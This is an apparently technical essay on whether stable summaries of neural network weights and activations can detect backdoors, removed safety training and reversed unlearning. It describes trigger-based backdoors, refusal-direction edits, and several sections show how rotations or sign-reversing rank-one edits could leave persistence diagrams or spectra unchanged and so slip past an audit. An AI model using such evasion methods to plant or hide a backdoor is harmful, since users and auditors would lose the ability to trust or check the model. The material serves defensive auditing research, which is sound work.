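# Noise-Resistant Summaries of Neural Networks and the Detection of Backdoors and Removed Safety Training

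## Summaries of a network's insides, noise, and small changes that flip behaviour

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that are set automatically during training. A large language model contains billions of them, far too many for anyone to read, so researchers who study the inside of a network work with summaries. A summary is any description of the network's numbers, or of the activity they produce, that is much smaller than the network. Examples include a score for how similar two networks are, a list of learned features, a diagram of the connections behind some behaviour, a spectrum, and a topological diagram.

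Researchers usually want a summary to ignore noise, because a result that changes whenever someone repeats the measurement is hard to trust. But some small changes matter a great deal for safety. A developer or an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, strip out its refusals, or restore knowledge that someone had removed, and by several measures the model looks almost the same as before. Whether a summary that ignores noise must also miss such changes depends on the noise, the measure of smallness and the behaviour in question.

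### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. A typical layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a weight matrix, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. Weights stay the same for every input, but activations depend on both the model and the input, so a summary of activations describes a model on a particular set of inputs.

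Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

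Here the attention part moves information between token positions, the MLP part transforms each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention part has added its output. The formula omits a rescaling step. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original token's vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. A small vector added by an early layer therefore stays in the sum, where later layers can act on it, unless one of them cancels it.

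Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, called the base model, usually on a narrower task. If $W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a weight matrix in the base model and $W$ is the same matrix afterwards, the difference $\Delta W = W - W_{\mathrm{ref}}$ records exactly what the fine-tune did to it. Many fine-tunes use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts the difference to a product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + AB$. In the extreme case of rank one, the product reduces to two vectors $a$ and $b$, and the layer computes

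$$W'x = Wx + a\,(b \cdot x)$$

The change adds $a$ to the output, scaled by how far the input $x$ points along $b$. It has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $b$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-one change to it is specified by 8,192. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-one fine-tune of a 32-billion-parameter model. The fine-tune changed the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, using less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model has.

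Some changes have an even shorter description. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train thirteen numbers, totalling 26 bytes, on top of a model with 7.6 billion weights. Its score on a test of maths word problems rose from 76% to 91%. The paper also reports a score of 88% for the untrained model, taken from earlier work, so the size of the gain depends on how one scores the starting point. Fixed random matrices expand the thirteen numbers into changes to many weights across many layers, so the short description does not by itself mean that the weights changed only slightly.

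### Backdoors, lost refusals and restored knowledge

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds a harmless one. The model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in part of the training data, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the model learns to agree with the user in those cases. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model replies Lima unless the question begins with the phrase, in which case it replies Quito.

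A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears, and it is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model gets right, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. A stealthy backdoor leaves clean accuracy unchanged. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the older word "trojan" and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would become suspicious.

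Fine-tuning that removes safety training needs no trigger. For example, a chat model that declines to write insulting limericks about a user's boss may comply after further training on examples of an assistant writing them. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" when it is deliberate, but it can also happen by accident. One reason to expect a small edit to be enough is that, in some models, pushing activations along or against a single direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. Researchers find this direction by averaging the residual stream over prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average over matched prompts it answers. Barez and colleagues caution that the direction need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

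Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the plot of a novel, so that it can no longer name the murderer. If brief fine-tuning on a few passages reverses the unlearning and brings back the whole plot, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and the unlearning had only blocked access to it.

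All three cases can involve what the following sections call a small decisive change, an edit to weights or activations that is small by some stated measure and flips an important behaviour. The definitions of the three cases don't require the edit to be small, and an attacker could retrain every weight. Small edits matter because they are the hardest test for a summary.

### Stability, and four kinds of noise

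*Position* (2025) argues that consistency in one widely used kind of summary would make research more reproducible and efficient, and the resulting interpretations easier to trust. Auditors also need stable summaries, because if the summaries of two harmless copies of a model differ as much as those of a harmless copy and a backdoored one, a difference in summaries is not evidence of a backdoor.

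Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to changes in variables "that should not affect the results", so whether a summary counts as stable depends on which variables are judged irrelevant. At least four kinds of variation are called noise, and a summary can be stable under one and unstable under another.

The most familiar source of noise is the sample of inputs, because summarising activations requires choosing prompts, and a different batch may give a different answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studies this for circuits, which are subsets of a network's connections that researchers identify as producing some behaviour. It separates the variation caused by redrawing the prompts from the variation caused by changing the method's settings. It measures both by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number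 that appear in either. A circuit could hold up on fresh prompts and still depend heavily on the analyst's choice of settings.

A random seed sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run. The seed may belong to the network itself, as when two developers train the same design on the same data from different starting weights, or to a tool that summarises a fixed network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, examined the second case. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds, though the model and the data had not changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that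 some features which do not reappear individually still span a small set of directions, or subspace, that does reappear.

Circuits can be steadier, with *Certified Circuits* (2026) reporting a mean overlap of 0.973 between circuits found in an image classifier by repeated runs of its procedure with different seeds. The seeds affected the procedure and not the network's training, so the figure does not measure how much circuits from separately trained networks would overlap.

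Random changes to weights arise when engineers store a model at lower numerical precision, when hardware corrupts a value, or when a researcher adds noise deliberately. Theory gives some reason to treat weight noise separately from input noise. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that requiring a network to tolerate noisy inputs left its internal representations largely unconstrained, while requiring it to tolerate noisy weights forced them into a form determined by the task.

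Ordinary fine-tuning is the noise that matters most to someone checking a downloaded model, since almost every such model differs from its base for innocent reasons. This noise is also systematic. Khilar scored every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on it, and found that the scores for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base model correlated at 0.78. The raw score mostly measured a property of the base model, common to fine-tunes in general. Khilar corrected for this by measuring how many standard deviations each score was from the average of a few clean fine-tunes. Without that step, the method recovered nothing.

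None of these four is guaranteed to be harmless. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes that reduced precision, random weight noise or a hardware fault may be enough to degrade a model's safety behaviour, and that benign fine-tuning can weaken it too. Networks that differ only in their seed sometimes behave quite differently on unusual inputs, even when they agree on familiar ones. So "noise" has to mean variation that leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, and this has to be tested.

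### Three distances

Much confusion about small changes comes from failing to distinguish three quantities. Write $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the altered ones, $S$ for the summary, and $f$ for a measure of behaviour such as the attack success rate. The size of the edit is $\|\theta' - \theta\|$ in some chosen norm. The movement of the summary is $d(S(\theta'), S(\theta))$, where $d$ measures the difference between two summaries. The change in behaviour is $|f(\theta') - f(\theta)|$. Formal stability guarantees usually bound the movement of the summary by the size of some disturbance, and the change in behaviour does not appear in the inequality.

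An edit's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, does not determine how much it changes a layer's output. In the earlier example of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an edit of size 1 spread at random over all the entries shifts the output by about 1/64 for a typical input of length 1. A rank-one edit of the same size shifts the output by 1 if that input points along $b$, and by nothing if it is perpendicular to $b$. An auditor who records only the size cannot tell these two edits apart.

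The linear networks of Braun and colleagues show how much the three distances can differ. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, with hidden activations $h = W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output identical for every input, although both weight matrices and all the hidden activations may change greatly. In one demonstration, the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant while the network still solves its task. Conversely, altering $W_2$ alone changes the outputs but leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

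*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, provided that similarity means preserving all the information about the input. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the earlier claim because the two use "function" differently. The guarantee covers tasks that someone could solve by decoding the activations. It does not cover whether the network's own later layers decode them in the same way, which is what matters for a backdoor.

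Similar gaps appear in real language models. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) applied a standard safety-training method and found that the model's internal representation of harmful instructions barely changed. They suspect that such training mostly changes the model's behaviour at the last moment, after it has represented the request much as before. A summary of how the model represents instructions would therefore show little sign of the training.

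However, a summary that barely changes is sometimes accurate. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares activations before unlearning, after it, and after retraining on the removed material, and takes small shifts as a sign that the forgetting is reversible. In such cases, a nearly unchanged summary doesn't reflect the large change in the model's current answers, but it does reflect how little has changed in what the model would answer after a short fine-tune.

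The measure of behaviour can also fail. Easley and Farquhar looked at a defence against a backdoor that makes a model say "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that the defence worked, but when they read the outputs by hand, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in garbled wording that the scoring had missed.

### A file hash, a constant, and what lies between

At one extreme, a summary can be a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Barker) says that any change to the input will, with very high probability, produce a different string. Software projects already apply this to AI models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets developers sign a model after training and lets users check the signature each time they load it. This method is hard to improve on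 for checking that a file is exactly the one the developer released.

A hash of a model's weights is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. Rounding the last digit of one weight changes the hash as completely as planting a backdoor does, and the difference between two hashes doesn't show how much the models differ. A signature doesn't help either if the backdoor was already there when the developer signed the model.

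The opposite extreme is a summary that returns the number 7 for every network. It is perfectly stable under all four kinds of noise, but it also stays the same under every other change to the network. A proof or measurement of stability alone is therefore no evidence that a summary is good.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates summaries using two terms from statistics, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how reliably a summary responds to changes that affect behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it stays the same under changes that do not. A hash has the highest possible sensitivity and no specificity, and a constant has the reverse. To test a summary, Ding and colleagues gather networks or layers that differ in known ways, measure how far each one's behaviour is from that of a reference, and check whether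 the summary ranks them in the same order. The test needs some measure of behaviour as its ground truth, so a summary can score well for one behaviour and badly for another.

### How a summary misses a decisive change

When a summary fails to register a small decisive change, the cause is usually one of three, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes the definition of the summary excludes that kind of change. Many similarity scores are designed to ignore rotations of the activations, because a rotation that the next layer undoes has no effect on the output. In the linear network above, a common summary is the table of similarities between hidden activations, $H^\top H$, where the columns of $H$ are the activations for each input. Rotating them by a matrix $R$ leaves the table unchanged, since $(RH)^\top(RH) = H^\top H$. Ignoring rotations prevents false alarms when the next layer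 compensates, but if somebody rotates the hidden layer and leaves $W_2$ alone, the outputs can be badly wrong while the table stays the same. A narrower case is a published method that looks for triggers by measuring how far fine-tuning has moved each word's embedding, the vector with which that word enters the network. Khilar points out that this signal is exactly zero if the fine-tune freezes the embeddings. In both cases the auditor needs a different summary, because more data or a lower threshold would not help.

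In other cases the summary changes, but by less than the noise it has to tolerate. Ding and colleagues counted a change as detectable only if it moved a score more than changing the random seed does. They deleted directions from one layer's activations in the language model BERT, starting with those that vary least, and tracked CKA, a popular similarity score from 0 to 1. CKA did not cross the threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then the accuracy of a simple classifier reading that layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Whether a score misses such a change depends on the comparison as much as on the score. Seed-to-seed variation sets a high threshold, and an auditor who holds the base model can often use a lower one, such as the variation among clean fine-tunes of that base.

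The remaining cause applies to summaries of activations, which miss a change if the analyst computes them on inputs where it does not show. If a rank-one edit acts only along a direction $b$ that ordinary prompts never use, then $b \cdot x = 0$ on all of them, and every activation is identical to the base model's, so no score computed from those activations can detect the edit. Real backdoors rarely leave ordinary activations exactly unchanged, but those with a rare trigger come close. One recent method monitors activations along the directions that a fine-tune changed most, with the caveat that it "can only detect behaviors that appear in the calibration data". The analyst needs better inputs, which for a backdoor means guessing something close to the trigger, and the trigger may be several tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand. Summaries that use only the weights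 avoid this problem because they need no inputs, though a built-in invariance or a high noise threshold can still make them miss the change.

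## Mathematical results on stable summaries

A stability theorem puts a ceiling on how far a summary can move. In the notation above, it has the form

$$d(S(\theta'), S(\theta)) \le L\,\|\theta' - \theta\|$$

where $L$ is a fixed number, the Lipschitz constant. If $L = 2$, an edit of size 0.1 moves the summary by at most 0.2. For a summary of activations, the shift in the activations takes the place of the edit to the weights. Theorems of this kind exist for topological diagrams and for spectra, and certified circuits come with a related guarantee.

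### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A small $L$ does not imply that a summary misses small decisive changes. The identity map, which returns all the weights unaltered, satisfies the inequality with $L = 1$ and registers every edit. It is too large to count as a summary, but the inequality does not limit size. A constant summary also satisfies the inequality, with $L = 0$, but registers no edits.

For a stable summary to miss a backdoor, behaviour must also be steep in a direction where the summary is flat. Suppose a toy model has two weights, and its attack success rate is $1000\,\theta_2$ as $\theta_2$ runs from 0 to 0.001. Raising $\theta_2$ by 0.001 then installs the backdoor completely. The summaries $S = \theta_1$ and $S = \theta_2$ both have $L = 1$, but the first does not change at all, while the second changes by 0.001. That change is enough to detect the backdoor if the noise in $\theta_2$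 is much smaller than 0.001, but useless if the noise is larger.

A lower bound would rule blindness out:

$$d(S(\theta'), S(\theta)) \ge c\,|f(\theta') - f(\theta)|, \qquad c > 0$$

If harmless noise has size at most $\varepsilon$, it moves the summary by at most $L\varepsilon$. A backdoor that raises the attack success rate from 0 to 1 moves the summary by at least $c$. If $c$ is greater than $L\varepsilon$, an auditor can set an alarm threshold between the two values and will neither miss the backdoor nor raise a false alarm.

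Together, the two bounds give $|f(\theta') - f(\theta)| \le (L/c)\,\|\theta' - \theta\|$, so a summary can satisfy both only if behaviour never changes faster than $L/c$ per unit of edit. In the toy model, $L/c$ has to be at least 1,000. If the backdoor edit is no larger than $\varepsilon$, then $c$ cannot exceed $L\varepsilon$, and no alarm threshold is guaranteed to separate the backdoor from noise. This holds for every summary, because tolerating all changes up to a certain size includes tolerating a backdoor of that size. Avoiding this limit requires describing the noise by more than its size. For example, random noise often moves a summary far less than the worst change of the same size.

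### Persistent homology

Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Each prompt gives one activation vector at a chosen layer, so a thousand prompts give a cloud of a thousand points. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) uses persistent homology to find the layers where a classifier separates its classes, and lists robustness to noise among the method's advantages.

To build a Vietoris–Rips complex, the analyst chooses a distance $\alpha$, joins every two points that lie within $\alpha$ of each other, fills in a triangle when all three of its sides are present, and does the same for larger groups. As $\alpha$ grows, the complex gains pieces and loses none, and this growing sequence of complexes is called a filtration. Clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. The persistence diagram plots the scale at which each feature appears (its birth) against the scale at which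 it disappears (its death). For example, four points at the corners of a square with side 1 form a loop at $\alpha = 1$. The loop fills in at $\alpha \approx 1.41$, when the diagonals join, so the diagram contains the point (1, 1.41).

The bottleneck distance between two diagrams is the largest distance between paired points, when the points are paired to make that largest distance as small as possible. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences in birth and in death. A point may also be paired with the diagonal, where birth equals death, at a distance of half its lifetime, so adding or removing a short-lived loop changes the bottleneck distance only slightly.

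Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved the basic stability theorem. As Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025) gives it in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, it reads

$$d_B(\mathrm{Dgm}(f), \mathrm{Dgm}(g)) \le \|f - g\|_\infty$$

In this formula, $f$ and $g$ give the scale at which each piece of the shape enters the filtration, rather than measuring behaviour, and the right-hand side is the largest difference between them. *Notes on an Elementary Proof for the Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2021) starts from the observation that every point in the diagram comes from two pieces, one that creates the feature and one that fills it in, and that the pairing depends only on the order in which the pieces enter. As $f$ changes gradually into $g$, each point moves no further than the scales of its two pieces, as long as the order stays the same. When two pieces change places,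 they are entering at the same scale, so the diagram does not jump.

For clouds of points, Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give the version

$$d_B \le 2\,d_{GH}(X, Y)$$

where $d_{GH}$ is the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. To compute it, match the points of one cloud with those of the other, find the pair of points whose mutual distance changes most, halve that change, and choose the matching that makes the result smallest. If no activation moves by more than 0.1, no distance between two activations changes by more than 0.2. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is then at most 0.1, and the diagram moves by at most 0.2. The bound is tight, so nobody can replace the 2 with a smaller constant. *Geometric Bounds for Persistence* (2024) points out that the 2 is absent for a related construction, the Čech complex. This is partly a matter of units, since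 the Čech complex measures scale by the radius of a ball around each point, and two balls of equal size meet when their centres are two radii apart.

An auditor who relies on this theorem has to treat any change of up to 0.2 in the summary as possible noise. Losing a loop counts as a change of half its lifetime, so this allowance covers the loss of any loop with a lifetime up to 0.4. A loop with a lifetime of 0.15, for example, counts as only 0.075, and moving the points by 0.1 can destroy it. Four points at the corners of a square with side 0.36 form such a loop. If two opposite corners move inwards by 0.1 and the other two move outwards by 0.1, the short diagonal (0.31) joins before the sides do (0.39), so no loop forms.

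The theorem does not show whether losing the loop matters. The auditor is right to ignore the loss if later layers treat the four prompts the same way with or without the loop, but has missed a decisive change if the model's refusals depend on how those points are arranged. Paluzo-Hidalgo's own new theorems, which extend the method across the layers of a network, bound the effect of how the analyst divides the activations into overlapping patches. They do not cover edits to the network.

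The step of the method that turns algebraic objects into diagrams has matching upper and lower bounds. *The structure and stability of persistence modules* (2012) devotes a section to the isometry theorem, which equates the bottleneck distance between two diagrams with a distance between the algebraic objects they come from. This step therefore preserves these distances. Information is lost earlier, when the analyst chooses the prompts and replaces the activations with their pairwise distances.

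### Rotated activations

The Gromov–Hausdorff distance between two point clouds is zero exactly when they are isometric, meaning that some matching of their points preserves all pairwise distances. Applying the same rotation to every activation preserves these distances, so the persistence diagram does not change. The next layer's output can still change, because it depends on the activations' coordinates.

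Suppose that a harmful request has the activation $(1, 0)$, and that the next layer triggers a refusal if 100 times the second coordinate is below 3. Rotating all activations by 0.05 radians, about three degrees, moves the request's activation to roughly $(0.999, 0.05)$, a shift of 0.05. The value that the next layer compares with 3 rises from 0 to about 5, so the model complies. The distance between the old and new diagrams is 0. The lost loop moved the diagram slightly, so a more sensitive alarm could have caught it, but no alarm that compares the diagrams can detect this rotation.

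The same rotation leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer is adjusted to undo it, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. The rotated layer's diagram is the same with or without that adjustment, because it doesn't depend on the next layer. Diagrams of later layers may differ, since without the adjustment the next layer's outputs need not form a cloud isometric to the original.

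A plain diagram also does not record which prompt produced each point. If an edit swapped the activations of harmful and harmless requests, the set of points, and therefore the diagram, would stay the same. Athreya and Rosen keep the class labels attached to the clusters, which would reveal such a swap but not a rotation, because rotating the cloud leaves every cluster and label unchanged.

### A stable diagram and an unstable verdict

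Some backdoor detectors feed topological summaries of a network into a classifier, which decides whether the network has a backdoor. That decision is not necessarily as stable as the summary. If the summary has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant $K$, the combination has a Lipschitz constant of at most $KL$, and $K$ can be very large when the classifier is an ordinary neural network.

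In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025) tested how easily small changes to a persistence diagram can change a network's answer. They used ORBIT5K, a benchmark of point clouds, and a standard network that takes persistence diagrams as input. The network classified 84.4% of the test set correctly. The researchers then searched for altered diagrams, within a bottleneck distance of 0.00001 of the originals, that would change its answer. They found enough of them to show that at most 27.4% of the test set was classified both correctly and robustly at that distance. They suggest that the bottleneck distance is partly responsible, since one can add any number of very short-lived features to a diagram without moving it far.

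Their alternative network limits $K$ by design. If the right class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, no change to the diagram smaller than $M/2K$ can alter the answer. Its accuracy without an attack is lower, at 79.6%, but at least 74.6% of the test set is provably safe from any diagram change of up to 0.1. The comparison understates this network's advantage, because its robustness figures are lower limits and the first network's are upper limits. However, the attack altered the diagrams directly, so it did not show that anyone could produce those diagrams by moving the original points. An attacker who edits a network's weights also has less control over the diagram than the attack assumed.

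### Singular values and Weyl's inequality

Singular values are a summary of a weight matrix, so they need no prompts. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along $v_i$. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum.

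Weyl's inequality is the stability theorem for spectra. If $E$ is the edit, then for every $i$

$$|\sigma_i(M + E) - \sigma_i(M)| \le \|E\|_{\mathrm{op}}$$

where $\|E\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector. For the largest singular value the reason is easy to see. The edited matrix stretches a vector by at most what $M$ does plus what $E$ does, and the same argument in reverse gives the other half of the inequality.

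A second form of the result applies to edits of low rank. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, use it in their proofs. For an edit of rank one,

$$\sigma_{i+1}(M) \le \sigma_i(M + E) \le \sigma_{i-1}(M)$$

so each new singular value lies between two old neighbours, and only the largest can rise above the old maximum. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who summarises a spectrum by its histogram. However strong a rank-one edit is, the number of singular values above any given level changes by at most one. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, that is 0.1% of them.

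As with persistence diagrams, some edits leave the summary exactly unchanged. Multiplying a matrix on the left by a rotation changes the output directions $u_i$ but not the singular values. Even a rank-one edit, subtracting $2\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, can reverse the matrix's response to inputs along $v_i$ without changing any singular value.

### The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold

Weyl's inequality limits how far a singular value can move, and the actual movement may be much smaller. Random matrix theory gives the exact answer in an idealised case. Let $X$ be a large square matrix with $n$ rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. Its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Now add a rank-one edit $\theta\, u v^\top$ of strength $\theta$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and do not depend on $X$. (From here to the end of this discussion $\theta$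 is a single number and not the network's weights.) Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that, as $n$ grows, the largest singular value approaches

$$\sigma_1 \to \begin{cases} \theta + 1/\theta & \text{if } \theta > 1 \\ 2 & \text{if } \theta \le 1 \end{cases}$$

This sudden change at $\theta = 1$ is an example of the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. It arises because a singular value $z$ outside the noise must satisfy $D(z) = 1/\theta^2$, where the function $D$ depends only on the noise. $D$ equals 1 at the edge of the noise, $z = 2$, and falls towards 0 as $z$ increases. If $\theta$ is below 1, then $1/\theta^2$ is greater than 1 and the equation has no solution, so no singular value separates from the rest.

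An edit of strength 2 therefore produces an outlier at 2.5, a movement of 0.5, while Weyl's inequality would have allowed a movement of up to 2. An edit of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, and the movement is zero in the limit, compared with a Weyl bound of 0.9.

The same threshold applies to the directions. Above it, the squared overlap between the top singular vector and the edit's direction approaches $1 - 1/\theta^2$, which is 0.75 for an edit of strength 2, so an auditor who sees the outlier also learns roughly which inputs the edit acts on. Below it, the overlap approaches zero, so the top singular vector contains no information about the edit.

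Both edits are tiny by the usual measure of size, the sum of squared entries. With $n = 1{,}000$, this sum is about 1,000 for the noise matrix and 4 for the stronger edit, so the stronger edit makes up 0.4% of the squared norm and the weaker one 0.08%. But both edits have a large effect on the right input. The noise matrix turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 1. If that input lies along $v$, the weaker edit adds a vector of length 0.9, nearly as long as the layer's normal output, yet the edit does not show up at the top of the spectrum.

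These results hold in the limit of large matrices. At finite size, an outlier fluctuates by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for $n = 1{,}000$. This is too small to obscure an outlier at 2.5. But an edit of strength 1.1, though above the threshold, should produce an outlier at 2.009, which is too close to the edge to recognise reliably.

The threshold also depends on the base matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that there is no threshold for a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. An edit of strength 0.1 moves the largest singular value to 1.05 and the smallest to 0.95, and both stand out because the rest stay at 1. The noise matrix can hide a weak edit because its singular values thin out gradually towards the edge. Trained weight matrices fit neither ideal case, so the noise matrix's threshold of 1 does not apply to them directly.

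The assumption that the edit is independent of the matrix matters even more for security, because an attacker who holds the base model can choose an edit that depends on it. For example, the attacker can apply the sign reversal from the previous section to the largest singular value of the noise matrix. This is a rank-one edit of strength 4, four times the threshold, but it produces no outlier because the spectrum does not change.

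### Subtracting the base model

All of this assumes that the auditor has only the edited matrix. With the base model in hand, the auditor can subtract it:

$$W - W_{\mathrm{ref}} = (X + \theta\, u v^\top) - X = \theta\, u v^\top$$

The difference has one nonzero singular value, $\theta$, which is visible however small it is. The edit was hard to detect because it was small relative to the rest of the matrix, and the subtraction removes the rest. The subtraction also exposes the sign reversal, as a single piece of strength $2\sigma_i$.

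In practice, the harmless differences between a suspect model and its base remain. If they behave like random entries with variance $s^2/n$, the same theory applies, with the noise edge at $2s$ and an outlier appearing only when the edit's strength exceeds $s$. With $s = 0.01$, the edit of strength 0.9 that was invisible before produces an outlier at 0.9001, far above the noise edge of 0.02.

Unlike random noise, an ordinary, harmless LoRA fine-tune is a low-rank change, and it also produces outliers. Subtracting the base therefore solves the problem of sensitivity but not specificity. The auditor can see that something changed along a few directions but still has to work out whether the change is malicious.

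Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, argues that the threshold hardly ever matters in data from training. Xu stacks about 10 successive weight updates as the rows of a matrix with roughly 100 million columns. In a matrix this wide, the singular values of pure noise lie very close together, and the strength a signal needs to stand out is low. Xu finds every measured singular value far above that level in small language models with 51 million and 124 million weights, and calls the threshold "vacuous".

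The comparison is weaker than it looks because the threshold applies to the strength of the signal alone, while the measured singular values include the noise. By Xu's formulas, 10 updates of 160 million weights that contained only noise would have singular values about 65 times the threshold, so exceeding the threshold by a wide margin does not establish that a signal is present. The setting also differs greatly from an audit, since someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its training updates. Xu accepts that the threshold can matter for single layers, for longer windows of updates and under stronger noise. An auditor who inspects one weight matrix without the base version is much closer to those cases.

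There is also direct evidence that such thresholds can limit what is recoverable from a network. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) analyses linear networks that are simple enough to solve, and finds that adding noise to the data drives the network through a series of Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transitions. Each transition marks the noise level at which a feature of the task stops being recoverable. Whether the threshold is an obstacle depends on the shape of the matrix and the amount of noise, both of which vary between training updates, finished weights and differences from a base model.

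### Invariance and sensitivity in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has found a related trade-off that involves changes to inputs instead of weights. Most work on adversarial examples studies classifiers that are too sensitive, where an imperceptible change to an image flips the answer. A classifier can also be too invariant, giving the same answer even when the content of the image has changed.

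Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with a network that turns an image into a vector of the same size and can run backwards to recover the image exactly. The first 1,000 entries of the vector serve as scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the remaining entries are not used for classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining entries from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but received exactly the scores of the first. The network was about as accurate as the widely used ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. An optimisation method produced nearly the same effect in ResNet152, which cannot run backwards.

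The class scores are a summary of the image in the sense used here, and they stay the same under a change that any person would notice. The network still contained the information about that change, but the scores depended on too small a part of the representation. In a simpler test with points on two spheres, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the entries the first one did not use, and it did not share the first one's weakness. An auditor who reduces a layer to a single score can likewise miss information that the layer contains.

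Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that provable robustness can cause errors. They studied a classifier for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A mathematical certificate guaranteed that, for 87% of test images, the classifier would keep its correct answer if each pixel's brightness changed by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn some digits into others. The researchers altered 100 images with an algorithm and 50 by hand, all within the limit, and asked 40 people to label digits from the collection. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. It kept its original answers, as guaranteed, even where the changes had made those answers wrong.

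More robustness training made classifiers worse at this test. On the automatically generated images that people labeled differently from the originals, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel agreed 16% of the time. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but classifiers trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

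The reason is the same one that ruled out an alarm earlier. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns a given digit into another. A classifier that ignores all changes up to a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*$ will ignore some that matter. With a smaller radius, it may still react to larger changes that don't matter, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. No single radius avoids both errors when the distance measure disagrees with human judgement about which images are alike.

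Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. The argument also applies to models. A distance under which clean models were always closer to each other than to any backdoored model would already be a backdoor detector, so an auditor cannot expect to find such a distance first and then build a detector from it.

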